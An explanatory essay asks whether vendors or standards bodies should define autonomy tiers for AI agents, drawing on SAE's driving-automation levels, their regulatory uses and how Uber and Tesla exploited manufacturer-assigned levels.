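# Who defines autonomy tiers for AI agents: vendors or standards bodies?

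## What is an autonomy tier, and what does defining one involve?

An autonomy tier, or autonomy level, is one step on a scale that sorts systems by how far they act without human involvement. The most familiar scale, SAE J3016, covers cars. An engineering association wrote it, and carmakers use it to label their own products. Researchers and companies have since proposed similar scales for AI agents, and AI laboratories have written their own tiers for their models' dangerous abilities. There is still no agreement on who should write the scale for agents, who should place products on it and who should check those placements. The two main candidates are vendors, which build or sell the systems, and standards bodies, which publish agreed technical documents.

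An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, with limited human direction, by taking actions through ordinary software tools such as a web browser, a file editor or a payment service. For example, a system that finds a train, buys the ticket and enters the journey in a calendar is an agent in this sense, while a chatbot that answers a question about train times is not. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition, even among the leading companies. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's description focuses on language models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The difference matters for autonomy because a system that chooses its own steps but stops for permission before each one fits Anthropic's wording fairly well but OpenAI's only loosely.

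### Why sort agents by autonomy

One reason is liability, because the amount of human supervision bears on who should answer for damage done by an automated system. In *Automation as alien*, the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan (2014) observed that a hardware failure in aviation is usually easy to detect and to blame on someone. More often, though, the situation is unclear, as when the weather is odd, the software wasn't designed for quite that case, or the pilot slightly misunderstood what the automation was doing. Sheridan wanted system developers to have clear guidelines on authority and responsibility. Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) attempt this for AI agents in *Separating Capability from Permission*, which links each level of autonomy to a typical kind of failure. While a human supervises, a failure is an unwanted action that someone may still reverse. Once humans only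 set the goal and the constraints, failures more often come from errors in design or specification. At the top level, they reflect gaps in how the organisation delegated its authority.

Tiers also help an organisation decide how much oversight an agent needs and which agents to buy. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) set out a scheme for this in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, published by the Responsible AI Institute. A low-risk agent gets documentation and audit logs, a medium-risk one also gets safeguards such as a kill switch, and a high-risk one may need outside validation and board approval. Liu and colleagues hope organisations will build the scheme into their "procurement gates", the checks a purchase must pass.

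Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which people misjudged what agents could do and when they needed to take over. Some hesitated to type a request because they could not tell how much the agent would do in response. A label stating which actions an agent takes on its own would address this confusion among the public, provided people understood the label.

These purposes may not need the same scale. A court wants to know who was supervising on the day of the accident, a buyer needs an answer months earlier, and a member of the public will probably read only one word or number.

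### One coding agent, three set-ups

An online shop might use a coding agent that can edit the shop's repository (its source code and change history), run the tests that check the code, and deploy the result (release it to the live website). A developer asks the agent to fix a fault that makes the checkout page reject valid postcodes. The agent reads the relevant files, edits one and runs the tests. A test fails, so the agent edits again, and when the tests pass, it deploys the fix. The shop could run this agent in three ways.

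| Set-up | Editing files | Running tests | Deploying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full approval | Human approves | Human approves | Human approves |
| Deployment approval | Agent proceeds alone | Agent proceeds alone | Human approves |
| No approval | Agent proceeds alone | Agent proceeds alone | Agent proceeds alone |

The rows differ in the agent's *autonomy*, which is how far its makers designed it, or its users allow it, to act without human involvement. The underlying model and tools are the same in every row, and so is the agent's *capability*, meaning what it is able to do regardless of what anyone allows. Suppose the agent's edit contains a mistake that the tests do not cover. Under full approval, the developer has a chance to notice it at the edit and again at the release, assuming they read the changes before clicking "yes". Under deployment approval, they have only the chance at the release.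 With no approval, the mistake reaches customers without the developer having a chance to review it.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They compare levels of autonomy using a single agent, with the same model, tools and computer, and the same request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI. At their lowest level, the user plans the research while the agent suggests search queries and summarises reports on demand. Two levels up, the agent draws up the plan and carries it out, and the user can comment on it but can no longer take over the work directly. This is a thought experiment without measurements, but it shows that an agent's autonomy can't be determined from its capability alone.

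*Permission* is what a deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to work) or a user allows the system to do. It overlaps with autonomy, because a rule about approvals is a kind of permission, but it also covers which actions are open to the agent at all. If the shop removes the agent's deployment password but lets it edit and test all night unattended, the agent has fewer permissions but a great deal of autonomy within them. Feng and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which an agent can use only a calculator but runs in the background all day without anyone watching. The vendor's design also limits the shop's choices. If the vendor built in a pause before every deployment and offered no way to switch it off, the shop cannot choose the bottom row of the table. If the vendor did offer a switch, it may not know which row a given customer is using, and any single tier it assigns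 to the product describes a default setting at best.

ExxonMobil deliberately gives two agents less autonomy than they are technically capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling sensor data. Zheng and colleagues rate its capability at the fourth of five levels because it can diagnose a gap and launch the repair as one continuous job. The company allows it only the third of five levels of autonomy because an unsupervised repair can corrupt downstream data systems. The other agent supports engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks itself, but the company restricts it to advice because the choice of a wrongly sized piece of equipment can't be undone once the equipment is down the well.

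These decisions depend largely on whether an action can be undone. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent that commits changes to a repository, which a developer can reverse, with an agent that sends commands to an industrial chemical process. The same distinction applies to the shop's agent. Someone can revert a bad edit using the version history. The shop can also withdraw a bad release, but it will already have lost the customers whom the release turned away.

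There is less agreement on how far capability limits autonomy. Zheng and colleagues allow a system at their lowest capability level only the lowest level of autonomy, though they grant that a weaker system may get more freedom within a tight scope. Feng and colleagues hold that a weak agent can run unattended if the job is simple enough, so the calculator agent would rank near the top of their scale but near the bottom of Zheng and colleagues' scale.

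### Where such scales come from

The idea predates AI agents by several decades. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied underwater vehicles with mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. They listed ten levels to describe how much of that work a computer could take over, and Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) reproduce the list in *Human control of AI systems*. At level 5 the "computer selects an action and implements it if human approves". At level 6 it "selects an action, informs human in plenty of time to stop it". At level 7 the "computer does the whole job and informs human what it did". From level 7 up, the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ mostly in how much the human learns about it. At level 10 the computer also decides whether to do the job.

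The shop's agent shows the list's appeal and a weakness. With full approval, the agent is at level 5. With no approval, it is at level 7 if it reports afterwards, or level 8 if the developer has to ask. With deployment approval, it has no single level, because the edits happen at level 7 and the release at level 5. The levels fit individual actions, so for a product that performs many kinds of action, somebody has to choose a rule for combining them, such as going by the most autonomous action or the most dangerous one.

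Another criticism, made in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), is that a single scale from human control to computer autonomy assumes that more of one means less of the other. The paper proposes two separate dimensions, with designers aiming high on both. That seems right for the coding agent. A developer with clear logs, one well-placed approval and a quick way to undo a release may have more real control than one who gets a prompt for every edited file. Tsamados and colleagues add that there is no proper guidance on applying the levels in different settings, and that the scale has become less relevant even among its original authors.

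No organisation maintained an official text of Sheridan's scale, and the wording drifted. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human-factors design standard, lists ten steps in new words, while Sheridan's own 2014 version has nine. In 1978 "level 9" meant a computer that decides what to tell the human, but in 2014 it meant one that ignores the human altogether. Such a change does little harm in a journal article, but it could be expensive in a contract that requires "no more than level 8".

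### Definitions, standards, certificates and laws

A *definition* fixes what a term means without requiring anyone to do anything, as in "A tier 2 coding agent pauses for human approval before it deploys." A *voluntary standard* is a document that an organisation agrees on and publishes, and that companies may choose to follow. It often contains definitions and may add requirements, for instance that the agent must show the human what is about to change and log the reply. *Certification* is a statement, usually from an independent body, that a particular product or company meets a standard. A *law* binds people whether or not they agreed to it, and a public authority can punish those who break it.

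Three organisations come up constantly in this field. SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, is a professional association whose committees write technical documents for the vehicle and aerospace industries. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies. With its sister organisation IEC, it published ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for managing AI within an organisation. ISO leaves certification to separate auditing firms. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. Its AI Risk Management Framework gives guidance on finding and handling the risks of AI systems. None of the three can fine a company for ignoring these documents. Liu and colleagues call the NIST and ISO guidance largely voluntary, in contrast to the European Union's AI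 Act, which is a law.

In practice the categories overlap. A voluntary document can become hard to avoid once everyone uses it. *A design space for automated material handling vehicles* describes J3016 as a de facto standard for passenger cars, although other standards exist. A legislature can copy a voluntary definition into a statute, and a large customer can write one into its contracts. A single document can also contain both requirements, which standards mark with "shall", and recommendations, which they mark with "should". The FAA chapter states that automated systems "shall" allow for manual control if the automation fails, but that automation of riskier tasks "should" stop at suggesting an action.

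### The four powers

To "define the tiers" can mean any of four things, and each of them is a power that someone has to hold.

*Writing the scale* means deciding how many tiers there are and what separates them. These choices can raise or lower a product's tier before anyone assesses it. The shop's agent under deployment approval belongs at level four of five on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user steps in only for consequential actions. On a plain reading of ExxonMobil's scale, it belongs at level three of five, because its unapproved actions are reversible and a human approves the rest.

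*Assigning a product* means placing a particular agent, in a particular configuration, on one of the tiers. The vendor, the customer or an outsider can do this. *Checking the assignment* means finding out whether it is true, which takes access to the settings and logs and perhaps a test of whether the agent stops where it should. *Attaching consequences* means deciding what follows from the tier. A buyer might turn the product down, an insurer might raise the premium, or a regulator might forbid a certain use, but quite often the tier has no consequences.

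Different actors often hold these powers. Sheridan and Verplank wrote a scale but had no say over anyone's product. Twenty-five years later, the FAA adopted a version of that scale and attached a consequence to it, advising that riskier tasks stay at the level of suggestions. SAE writes the levels in J3016, and the carmaker assigns them to its own systems. The Responsible AI Institute wrote the tiers in its scheme and recommends the controls, while users choose the autonomy level of their own agents. Liu and colleagues concede that users may interpret the criteria differently and reach different results. Feng and colleagues propose that a third-party body issue "autonomy certificates" to developers.

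ExxonMobil, by contrast, holds all four powers. It wrote its scale, rates its own agents, reviews them through its own risk process, and decides what they may do. The company runs these agents in its own operations, so it would bear much of the harm from an overgenerous rating. The same four powers are more worrying when a vendor holds them over a product it sells, because a flattering tier may help sales while the customer bears much of the damage. AI laboratories are close to that position with the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, the published policies that tie stronger safeguards to dangerous abilities.

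Each scale can require choosing between vendors and standards bodies up to four times, and the answers affect one another. A tier defined by an independent committee protects a buyer very little if the seller picks the tier and nobody checks the settings. A vendor's own scale could protect the same buyer fairly well if its terms were precise and an auditor with access to the logs tested them.

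## How do the SAE driving levels work, and how did they spread?

SAE first published J3016 in January 2014 and has revised it three times since. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), is 41 pages long and consists largely of definitions, and the levels depend mainly on three of them.

The *dynamic driving task* is the moment-to-moment work of driving in traffic. It includes steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road and responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres such as lane changes, and signalling to other road users. It excludes choosing a destination or route.

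*Fallback* is the response when the system fails or leaves the conditions it can handle. A human takes over the driving, or either the human or the system brings the car to a stable stop, which SAE International calls a "minimal risk condition". SAE treats driving and fallback as separate functions because a system may drive well in traffic and still be unable to perform the fallback.

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions the manufacturer designed the feature for. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

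SAE levels apply to individual features rather than to whole cars. The same car might offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant and a Level 4 parking feature, and its level at any moment is that of the feature in use. Each feature's level depends on the answers to five questions.

| Question about the feature | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Does it steer or control speed on a sustained basis? | Level 0, no driving automation | Next question |
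| Does it do both at once? | Level 1, driver assistance | Next question |
| Does it also do all the watching and responding? | Level 2, partial automation | Next question |
| Does it also perform the fallback whenever needed? | Level 3, conditional automation | Next question |
| Can it do all this wherever a typical human driver could? | Level 4, high automation | Level 5, full automation |

"Sustained" means that the feature keeps working as traffic changes around it. This excludes automatic emergency braking, which acts only for a moment, and plain cruise control, which holds a speed without reacting to the car in front. The human's role changes most between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2 the human is the driver, even if the car does all the steering and braking, but from Level 3 the system drives whenever it is engaged.

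### A traffic-jam feature at three levels

Suppose a carmaker sells a feature that steers, keeps its distance, and stops and starts with the queue in motorway traffic jams. That answers the first two questions, so the feature is at Level 2 or above. The remaining questions are who watches the road and who responds when something goes wrong.

At Level 2, the driver has to watch the road because the feature may recognise most of what happens in a traffic jam but can't recognise or respond to some events. If a motorcyclist falls between the lanes and the feature doesn't react, the driver has to brake without any prompt from the car. A driver who reads email during the jam still has the job of watching the road, but is neglecting it.

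At Level 3, the feature does all the watching and responding, and the person in the driver's seat may stop supervising. That person becomes a "fallback-ready user", who must be able to drive and must respond when the car issues a request to intervene. In one of SAE International's examples, a feature that drives in traffic jams reaches a crash scene it can't handle. It issues the request and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person takes over and steers around the wreck. It does the same when the jam clears, because free-flowing traffic is outside its operational design domain. The person must also notice an obvious breakdown, such as a burst tyre, without a request from the car.

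At Level 4, the feature may still prompt the person to drive, but nobody has to respond. If the person is asleep when the jam clears, the feature stops the car safely by itself, perhaps by pulling onto the hard shoulder and switching on the hazard lights.

Some Level 3 designs resemble Level 4. A feature that can pull over when the hard shoulder is empty, but needs a human when there is no shoulder, is Level 3 because it can't perform the fallback every time. A car that stops in its lane after the user ignores a request to take over is also Level 3. SAE calls this kind of stop a "failure mitigation strategy" and leaves it outside the scale.

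In ordinary driving, all three versions could behave identically. They differ in what the manufacturer expects of the person inside, and this difference becomes visible only when something unusual happens.

### "Assigned, rather than measured"

According to section 8.2 of J3016, levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect the manufacturer's design intent. SAE International's reason is that no complete set of tests could conclusively verify a feature's level. A claim of Level 4 covers every relevant failure and every exit from the operational design domain, and a test track can stage only some of them. The manufacturer assigns the level because it knows how it designed, developed and tested the feature. It also sets the operational design domain and defines the feature's proper use.

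Under this rule, poor performance does not automatically change a level. A feature designed for Level 5 keeps that level even on a road it can't handle. Human supervision doesn't change the level either. A company testing a Level 4 prototype may put a trained driver behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene. This looks like Level 2, but SAE says it is incorrect to classify the prototype that way. The rule prevents a company from lowering a system's level just by putting someone in the seat, but it also allows an unfinished system to be labeled with a level it hasn't yet achieved.

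An SAE level therefore describes the autonomy a system is intended to have, not what it has proved able to do or what anyone allows it to do on a given day. By the same logic, if the vendor had designed the online shop's coding agent to run alone, the agent would keep a high level even while a developer approved its every action.

Even the line between Levels 4 and 5 can depend on why the manufacturer restricts where a car can drive. A car that can drive throughout the United States but won't cross into Canada or Mexico may still count as Level 5 if the restriction is legal or commercial. It is Level 4 if the restriction is due to a limit of the technology, even though the car would behave the same way at the border.

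The manufacturer can't choose just any level, though. SAE International accepts that someone can correctly say a feature doesn't meet the definition of Level 4 because it occasionally relies on a remote human for fallback. The user's role also depends on both the design and the instructions the user receives, so a manual that tells the driver to watch the road at all times is evidence against a claim of Level 3. An outsider with access to the design documents could probably catch many wrong labels, but SAE doesn't appoint one, and J3016 doesn't require manufacturers to show the documents to anyone.

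J3016 is not a specification and imposes no requirements (Section 8.1). According to SAE, if a supposed Level 4 feature turns out to be Level 3, that alone doesn't make it "non-compliant" or "unsafe". A correct label doesn't make a feature safe either, since a Level 4 car may drive badly.

Section 8.3 adds that the levels are nominal rather than ordinal, so the numbers are only names, and Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3. SAE gives the example of airport shuttles, which have run at Level 4 on enclosed tracks for decades. A Level 3 feature that handles open roads and bad weather is much harder to build. Fractional levels such as 2.5 are also wrong, though companies have advertised "Level 2+".

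The levels are ordered by how much of the driving the human has handed over, so the claim that they have no order is only half convincing. Each of the five questions builds on the one before, and SAE lists a "step-wise progression" among its improvements to an earlier German scale. A legislator who writes "Level 3 or above" is relying on that order, but it gives little indication of difficulty or safety.

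To judge those, a reader also needs the operational design domain. SAE calls the combination of level and domain a "usage specification". This half of the scheme is less developed. According to NIST, an exploratory group under SAE's committee first met with vehicle developers and manufacturers in February 2024 to work out what a usage specification should contain.

### From a German legal study to a joint ISO edition

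The SAE levels grew out of a study by the German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) on the legal consequences of increasing vehicle automation. BASt sorted driving into five degrees, from "driver only" to "fully automated". The English version of the study dates from July 2013. SAE's task force reviewed the study, talked to the institute and, by SAE International's account, largely adopted its levels. It added a sixth level for cars that can drive in all conditions a human could manage, changed the names and defined supporting terms such as "dynamic driving task".

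The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, had published its own scale in May 2013. It ran from 0 to 4, and its top level covered any car that could drive itself for an entire trip. SAE divided such cars between Levels 4 and 5, so "Level 4" had two meanings in the United States for more than two years.

The first edition of SAE's taxonomy, published in January 2014, used the loose term "driving mode" where later editions use "operational design domain". The second edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), was 30 pages long, and a third followed in June 2018. That year SAE and ISO formed a joint working group, which SAE said had representatives from nine countries.

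The group's work became the April 2021 edition. SAE International's *Amending the Automated-driving ‘Constitution’* lists among the edition's main changes a clearer line between Levels 3 and 4 and new terms for remote support. A "remote assistant" may, for example, tell a stationary car that the object ahead is only an empty bag, while a "remote driver" steers or brakes from a distance, which does not count as automation.

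ISO published a technically equivalent text in August 2021. The international carmakers' association, OICA, had already aligned its version of the German levels with SAE's, including the sixth level.

Another revision is under way. iTeh's catalogue entry for the ISO text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, lists June 2023 as the start of the "to be revised" stage. A project page with the same title from DIN, the German standards institute, gives August 2023 as the start of work on a successor and lists it as a committee draft.

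### Who wrote it, and what they took from industry

SAE's On-Road Automated Driving Committee and an ISO working group on vehicle control prepared the 2021 edition, which does not name their members. SAE International describes its standards writers as volunteer engineers and other professionals who act as individuals, not as representatives of their organisations. The SAE committee's chair in 2021, Barbara Wendling, worked for Quantitative Scientific Solutions rather than a carmaker. Drafters who act as individuals have some protection from company influence, but many of the engineers who know driving automation features best learned about them at the companies that build them. Without a list of members, readers can't tell how many of the drafters did.

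One of the six drafting principles was that J3016 should be "consistent with current industry practice", a phrase SAE does not define. SAE explains another principle, consistency with "prior art", as starting with what exists and changing only what is necessary. The committee also aimed to describe how manufacturers and drivers share the work, not to prescribe how they should. The influence of existing practice is clearest in who assigns the level. Carmakers already decided what their features would do and wrote the owner's manuals, and J3016 lets them decide the level as well. A committee that had started from the needs of buyers or accident investigators might have asked carmakers to provide some evidence with the level.

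The committee sometimes departed from industry practice. It recommends against the terms "self-driving" and "autonomous", which companies use freely, because people apply them to very different systems. It also defined Level 5 when nobody had such a car to sell.

### Federal adoption and a promise to check

In September 2016, the US Department of Transportation adopted SAE's levels in its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, and NHTSA dropped its own scale. The policy grouped Levels 3 to 5 as "highly automated vehicles" and directed most of its guidance at them. It left manufacturers responsible for classifying their own systems under SAE's definitions. NHTSA said it would review these classifications and tell a manufacturer when it disagreed.

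This was the closest the federal government came to pairing SAE's scale with an outside check, but the check was weak because the policy was guidance and NHTSA promised only advice. In September 2017 the department replaced the policy with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, voluntary guidance that encouraged companies to publish assessments of their own safety. Manufacturers kept assigning levels, but NHTSA's review of those designations appears to have lapsed with the old policy.

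### How legal duties came to depend on the level

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for testing autonomous vehicles on public roads, wrote SAE's levels into rules that took effect in April 2018. The rules applied to test vehicles that could operate at Levels 3, 4 or 5. Companies testing without a driver on board had to certify that their systems were at Level 4 or 5.

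Permit holders had to train their test drivers, show that they could pay $5 million in damages, report collisions, and report each year how often the automation had disengaged. A company testing a Level 2 feature had none of these duties. Companies therefore had a reason to keep their cars classified below Level 3, and both Uber and Tesla have argued that California's permit rules did not cover their cars.

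The federal example is an order requiring companies to report crashes, which NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), has been in force since 16 June 2025. It uses J3016's definitions, so each level "means the same as and is coterminous with" the matching section of the standard's 2021 edition. The order covers crashes on public roads in which the driving automation feature was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the impact, and the duty to report depends on the level.

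| Most serious result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a struck pedestrian or cyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | No report | Report within five days |
| Property damage above $1,000 | No report | Report by the middle of the next month |

Suppose a car with its traffic-jam feature engaged hits a van, nobody is hurt, and a truck tows the van away. The manufacturer must report the crash within five days if the feature is Level 3, but need not report it if the feature is Level 2. The order does not cover Level 1 features. A company that fails to report fully or truthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

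NHTSA also adopted SAE's principle of design intent. A prototype counts as an automated driving system, and carries the heavier duties, if its maker intends the mature version to work at Level 3 or above, even if a safety driver is on board during testing. This closes one loophole, but it also makes a legal duty depend on a company's plans. If two companies tested very similar prototypes with similar safety drivers, and only one was aiming for Level 4, only that company would have to report the towed van.

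The order has no procedure for settling disputes over a system's level. In practice, each company classifies its own system, and NHTSA can pursue it later for failing to file required reports.

The public may also see less than the regulator does, because companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items in a report confidential. One is whether the car was inside its operational design domain. If that is withheld, a reader who knows the level still can't tell whether the feature crashed in conditions it was built for.

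The 2025 order runs for three years. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* describes a plan to make the reporting requirement permanent by regulation. In 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation asked the White House budget office, which must approve such data collection, to reinstate its approval for another three years.

### A shared vocabulary

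J3016 has largely met its drafters' aim of giving engineers, lawyers, officials and journalists the same vocabulary. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking called it the de facto global standard because the US Department of Transportation uses it. The joint edition with ISO and carmakers' alignment with SAE's levels are better evidence of global adoption than one country's policy.

Other standards now build on it. ISO's *Road vehicles — Retrospective safety performance assessment for Automated Driving Systems*, a working draft on assessing the safety record of such systems after their release, uses the joint edition's definition of an automated driving system. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Truck and Bus Automated Vehicle Systems* (2025) is only seven pages long, partly because the levels already exist.

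In an interview, SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Wendling said she wanted to keep J3016 at a "Constitution" level and let other task forces write detailed definitions consistent with it. That restraint probably helped J3016 spread. The six levels have kept their numbers through every revision, anyone can download the text for free, and carmakers had little reason to resist a scale that imposed no requirements and that they would apply to their own products themselves.

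The common vocabulary also makes disagreements easier to settle. Before J3016, two people could argue over whether a car was "autonomous" and mean different things by the word. SAE International notes that some people still reserve it for Level 5, others apply it to every level, and some state laws use it for roughly Level 3 and up. With the levels, a regulator and a carmaker who disagree about whether a car is Level 2 or Level 3 know they are arguing over whether a human has to watch the road.

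The levels have also reached the general press. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026), an August 2026 article about robotaxis for a general technology audience, used two level numbers in its headline. It is less clear how much the public understands them. In SAE Update (2022), Niedermeyer, a spokesman for PAVE, a group that educates the public about automated vehicles, admitted that the group had not done enough to explain why the distinctions matter. He said people outside the industry could easily see the whole debate as nerds "quibbling over some words".

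## How have manufacturers ignored or gamed the driving levels?

Under J3016, the manufacturer chooses the level, and where legal duties depend on the level, it has a reason to choose a low one. It also wants buyers to believe the car can do a lot. Companies have told regulators that their features count only as driver assistance, sold those features under names that suggest far more, and advertised intermediate levels such as "Level 2+" that SAE does not recognise.

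### Uber's week in San Francisco

In December 2016, Uber began offering rides in San Francisco in Volvos that ran its self-driving software, without a California testing permit. California's rules did not yet include SAE's levels, so the dispute was over the state's legal definition of an autonomous vehicle, which covered cars capable of driving without a person's "active physical control or monitoring". Uber argued that its cars fell outside the definition because someone in the driver's seat had to monitor them (Fortune, 2017). The company added that its software was "not ready" to drive without that person, and that the cars worked the same way as a Tesla on Autopilot, according to CapRadio's *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations* (2016).

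Companies put safety drivers in prototypes because the prototypes aren't ready, so this argument would exempt almost every test of a self-driving car. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith criticised Uber at the time and returned to the point five years later in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2021), arguing that California had written rules for testing with a driver and that those rules had to apply to somebody. At least 23 other companies had obtained permits by March 2017, including Google, Ford and Tesla.

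Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, said the permit cost only $150. It suspected that Uber objected to the permit's reporting requirements, which would have shown the public how often a human had to take over.

Uber's tests lasted a week. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) moved to revoke the registrations of 16 cars because Uber had not properly marked them as test vehicles, and Uber took them off the road (Thanawala, 2016, *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads*). The DMV could act without Uber's agreement because it controlled the registrations.

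### What Tesla told the California DMV

In October 2020, Tesla released "Autosteer on City Streets" to a small group of employees and customers. A year later, NHTSA wrote in a letter to Tesla that the feature drives to a destination the driver has chosen, responds to stop signs and traffic signals, and turns at intersections. City Streets was the newest part of a package that Tesla sold as "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), and the early release became known as the FSD beta.

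The DMV asked whether Tesla planned to relax its demand for human supervision once all customers had the feature. Tesla answered in two letters, which the transparency website PlainSite later published. The Deep Dive reported that Tesla wrote in November 2020 that City Streets "continues to firmly root the vehicle in SAE Level 2 capability". Tesla also listed things the software could not recognise or respond to, including emergency vehicles, construction zones and debris on the road.

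In the December letter, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla's communications with DMV over Full Self-Driving are released*, Tesla wrote that it expected no changes that would "shift the responsibility for the entire DDT [dynamic driving task] to the system". A final release of City Streets would therefore stay at Level 2. That same month, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in an interview that he was "extremely confident" of reaching Level 5 by the end of 2021, according to Ars Technica (2021).

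DMV officials raised the mismatch on a call with Tesla in March 2021, and the California DMV (2021) later released its notes. The officials asked for an engineer's view, and Tesla's CJ Moore told them that Musk's tweet did not match "engineering reality" and that Tesla was at Level 2. Tesla said that reaching a higher level would take something like one or two million miles per driver intervention. Strictly speaking, that is the wrong test, because the level depends on design intent, not reliability. Tesla had defended the Level 2 label in its December letter by describing what it meant to release, but on the call it pointed to how well the software performed.

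In its follow-up letter in April, the DMV repeated that Tesla classified the feature as Level 2, asked the company to describe it clearly to the public, and recorded Tesla's promise to seek permits before operating anything at Level 3 or above. By the time of the call, drivers in the pilot, most of them in California, had covered more than 153,000 miles. Tesla still reported no disengagements for 2020, saying it had not tested any vehicle in autonomous mode on the state's public roads.

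### Did Tesla's own description fit Level 4?

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, thought Tesla's label was wrong. In *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (JURIST, 2021), they base their case on J3016 and Tesla's own statements.

1. A feature's level follows from what the manufacturer intends the production version to do.
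2. At Level 4, nobody expects the user to intervene.
3. Tesla's website described FSD as a system "designed" for short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", in "almost all circumstances".
4. A supervising test driver does not lower the level of a prototype.
5. The customers using the beta were test drivers. Tesla selected them and called them beta testers.

It follows that Tesla was testing a Level 4 feature on public roads. If Tesla expected its eventual users to perform the fallback, the feature would be Level 3, which California also regulates. Widen and Koopman add that the state allows only a manufacturer's employees, contractors and designees to test, and that customers driving their own cars don't seem to qualify. On that reading, Tesla had already deployed an autonomous vehicle without the required permit.

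The argument depends most on its third premise, which is open to challenge. The same web page described unsupervised driving as a future feature that would follow billions of miles of experience and regulatory approval. The best reply is in Tesla's December letter. If design intent decides the level, the version that matters is the one Tesla meant to release, and Tesla had told the DMV that this version would leave the driver responsible. Widen and Koopman find the letter evasive because Tesla classified a "final release" and not the current beta, and might keep the feature in beta forever. This objection is hard to reconcile with their first premise, under which the intended final version is what counts. Their criticism of the November letter is stronger, because in it Tesla described only what the software could do at the time.

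Tesla's letter also described City Streets, a single feature, while its website described FSD, the package that Musk kept promising would one day drive by itself. Level 2 was correct if City Streets was a driver-assistance product in its own right, but if it was an early version of a self-driving system, customers were testing a Level 4 system. Smith distinguishes a system's "functional level", what its developer assumes it can do now, from its "aspirational level", what the developer hopes it will achieve. He agrees that FSD was functionally driver assistance, but concludes that Tesla was testing an unfinished automated system and should have followed the testing rules.

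In practice, a reader could infer the company's intention from its letters or from its advertising and reach opposite conclusions. Frequent software updates make this worse, because they can turn a customer's car into a different product overnight without anyone announcing a new design.

### The "Level 2 loophole"

In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman defines the "Level 2 loophole" as a company's ability to escape the rules for autonomous vehicles by involving a person somehow and declaring the system Level 2. Uber tried to use this loophole, and Tesla did use it. Koopman writes that the difference between a Level 2 car and a Level 4 prototype with a safety driver is "essentially in the mind of the manufacturer". He expects the loophole to widen with remote supervision, because a company could have one employee watch ten robotaxis over a video link and argue that all ten are at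 Level 2.

The low label had some merit. FSD did need supervision, and telling customers that they had a Level 4 car could have encouraged them to stop watching software that failed to recognise emergency vehicles. But California could have told drivers to keep watching and still required Tesla to report crashes and train its testers, because the driver's instructions and the company's duties don't have to depend on the same number. In January 2022, the DMV told a state senator that it would "revisit" whether its testing rules covered the beta, partly because of videos of dangerous use, Teslarati reported.

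The vendor of the online shop's coding agent could exploit a law in the same way. If the law exempted agents that wait for human approval, the vendor could add an approval button and claim the exemption, even if customers routinely clicked "yes" without reading what they were approving.

### Selling Level 2 as "Full Self-Driving"

Widen and Koopman warned that if Tesla denied any intention of building a Level 4 system, the name "Full Self-Driving" would be misleading. The DMV later pursued Tesla over the name.

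Tesla had used the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department filed accusations against Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences in November 2023. The accusations covered both names and the sentence on Tesla's website about trips with no action required. Widen and Koopman had treated that sentence as a sincere statement of what Tesla was designing, but the DMV treated it as a false statement about what the cars could do.

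Tesla first argued that the DMV had known about the names for years and that the case violated the company's right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). At a June 2024 hearing, its lawyers argued that the company had told drivers in numerous disclosures to supervise the car. They also argued that "capability" meant the cars would drive themselves after future updates, not that they already could, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). The judge let the case go ahead.

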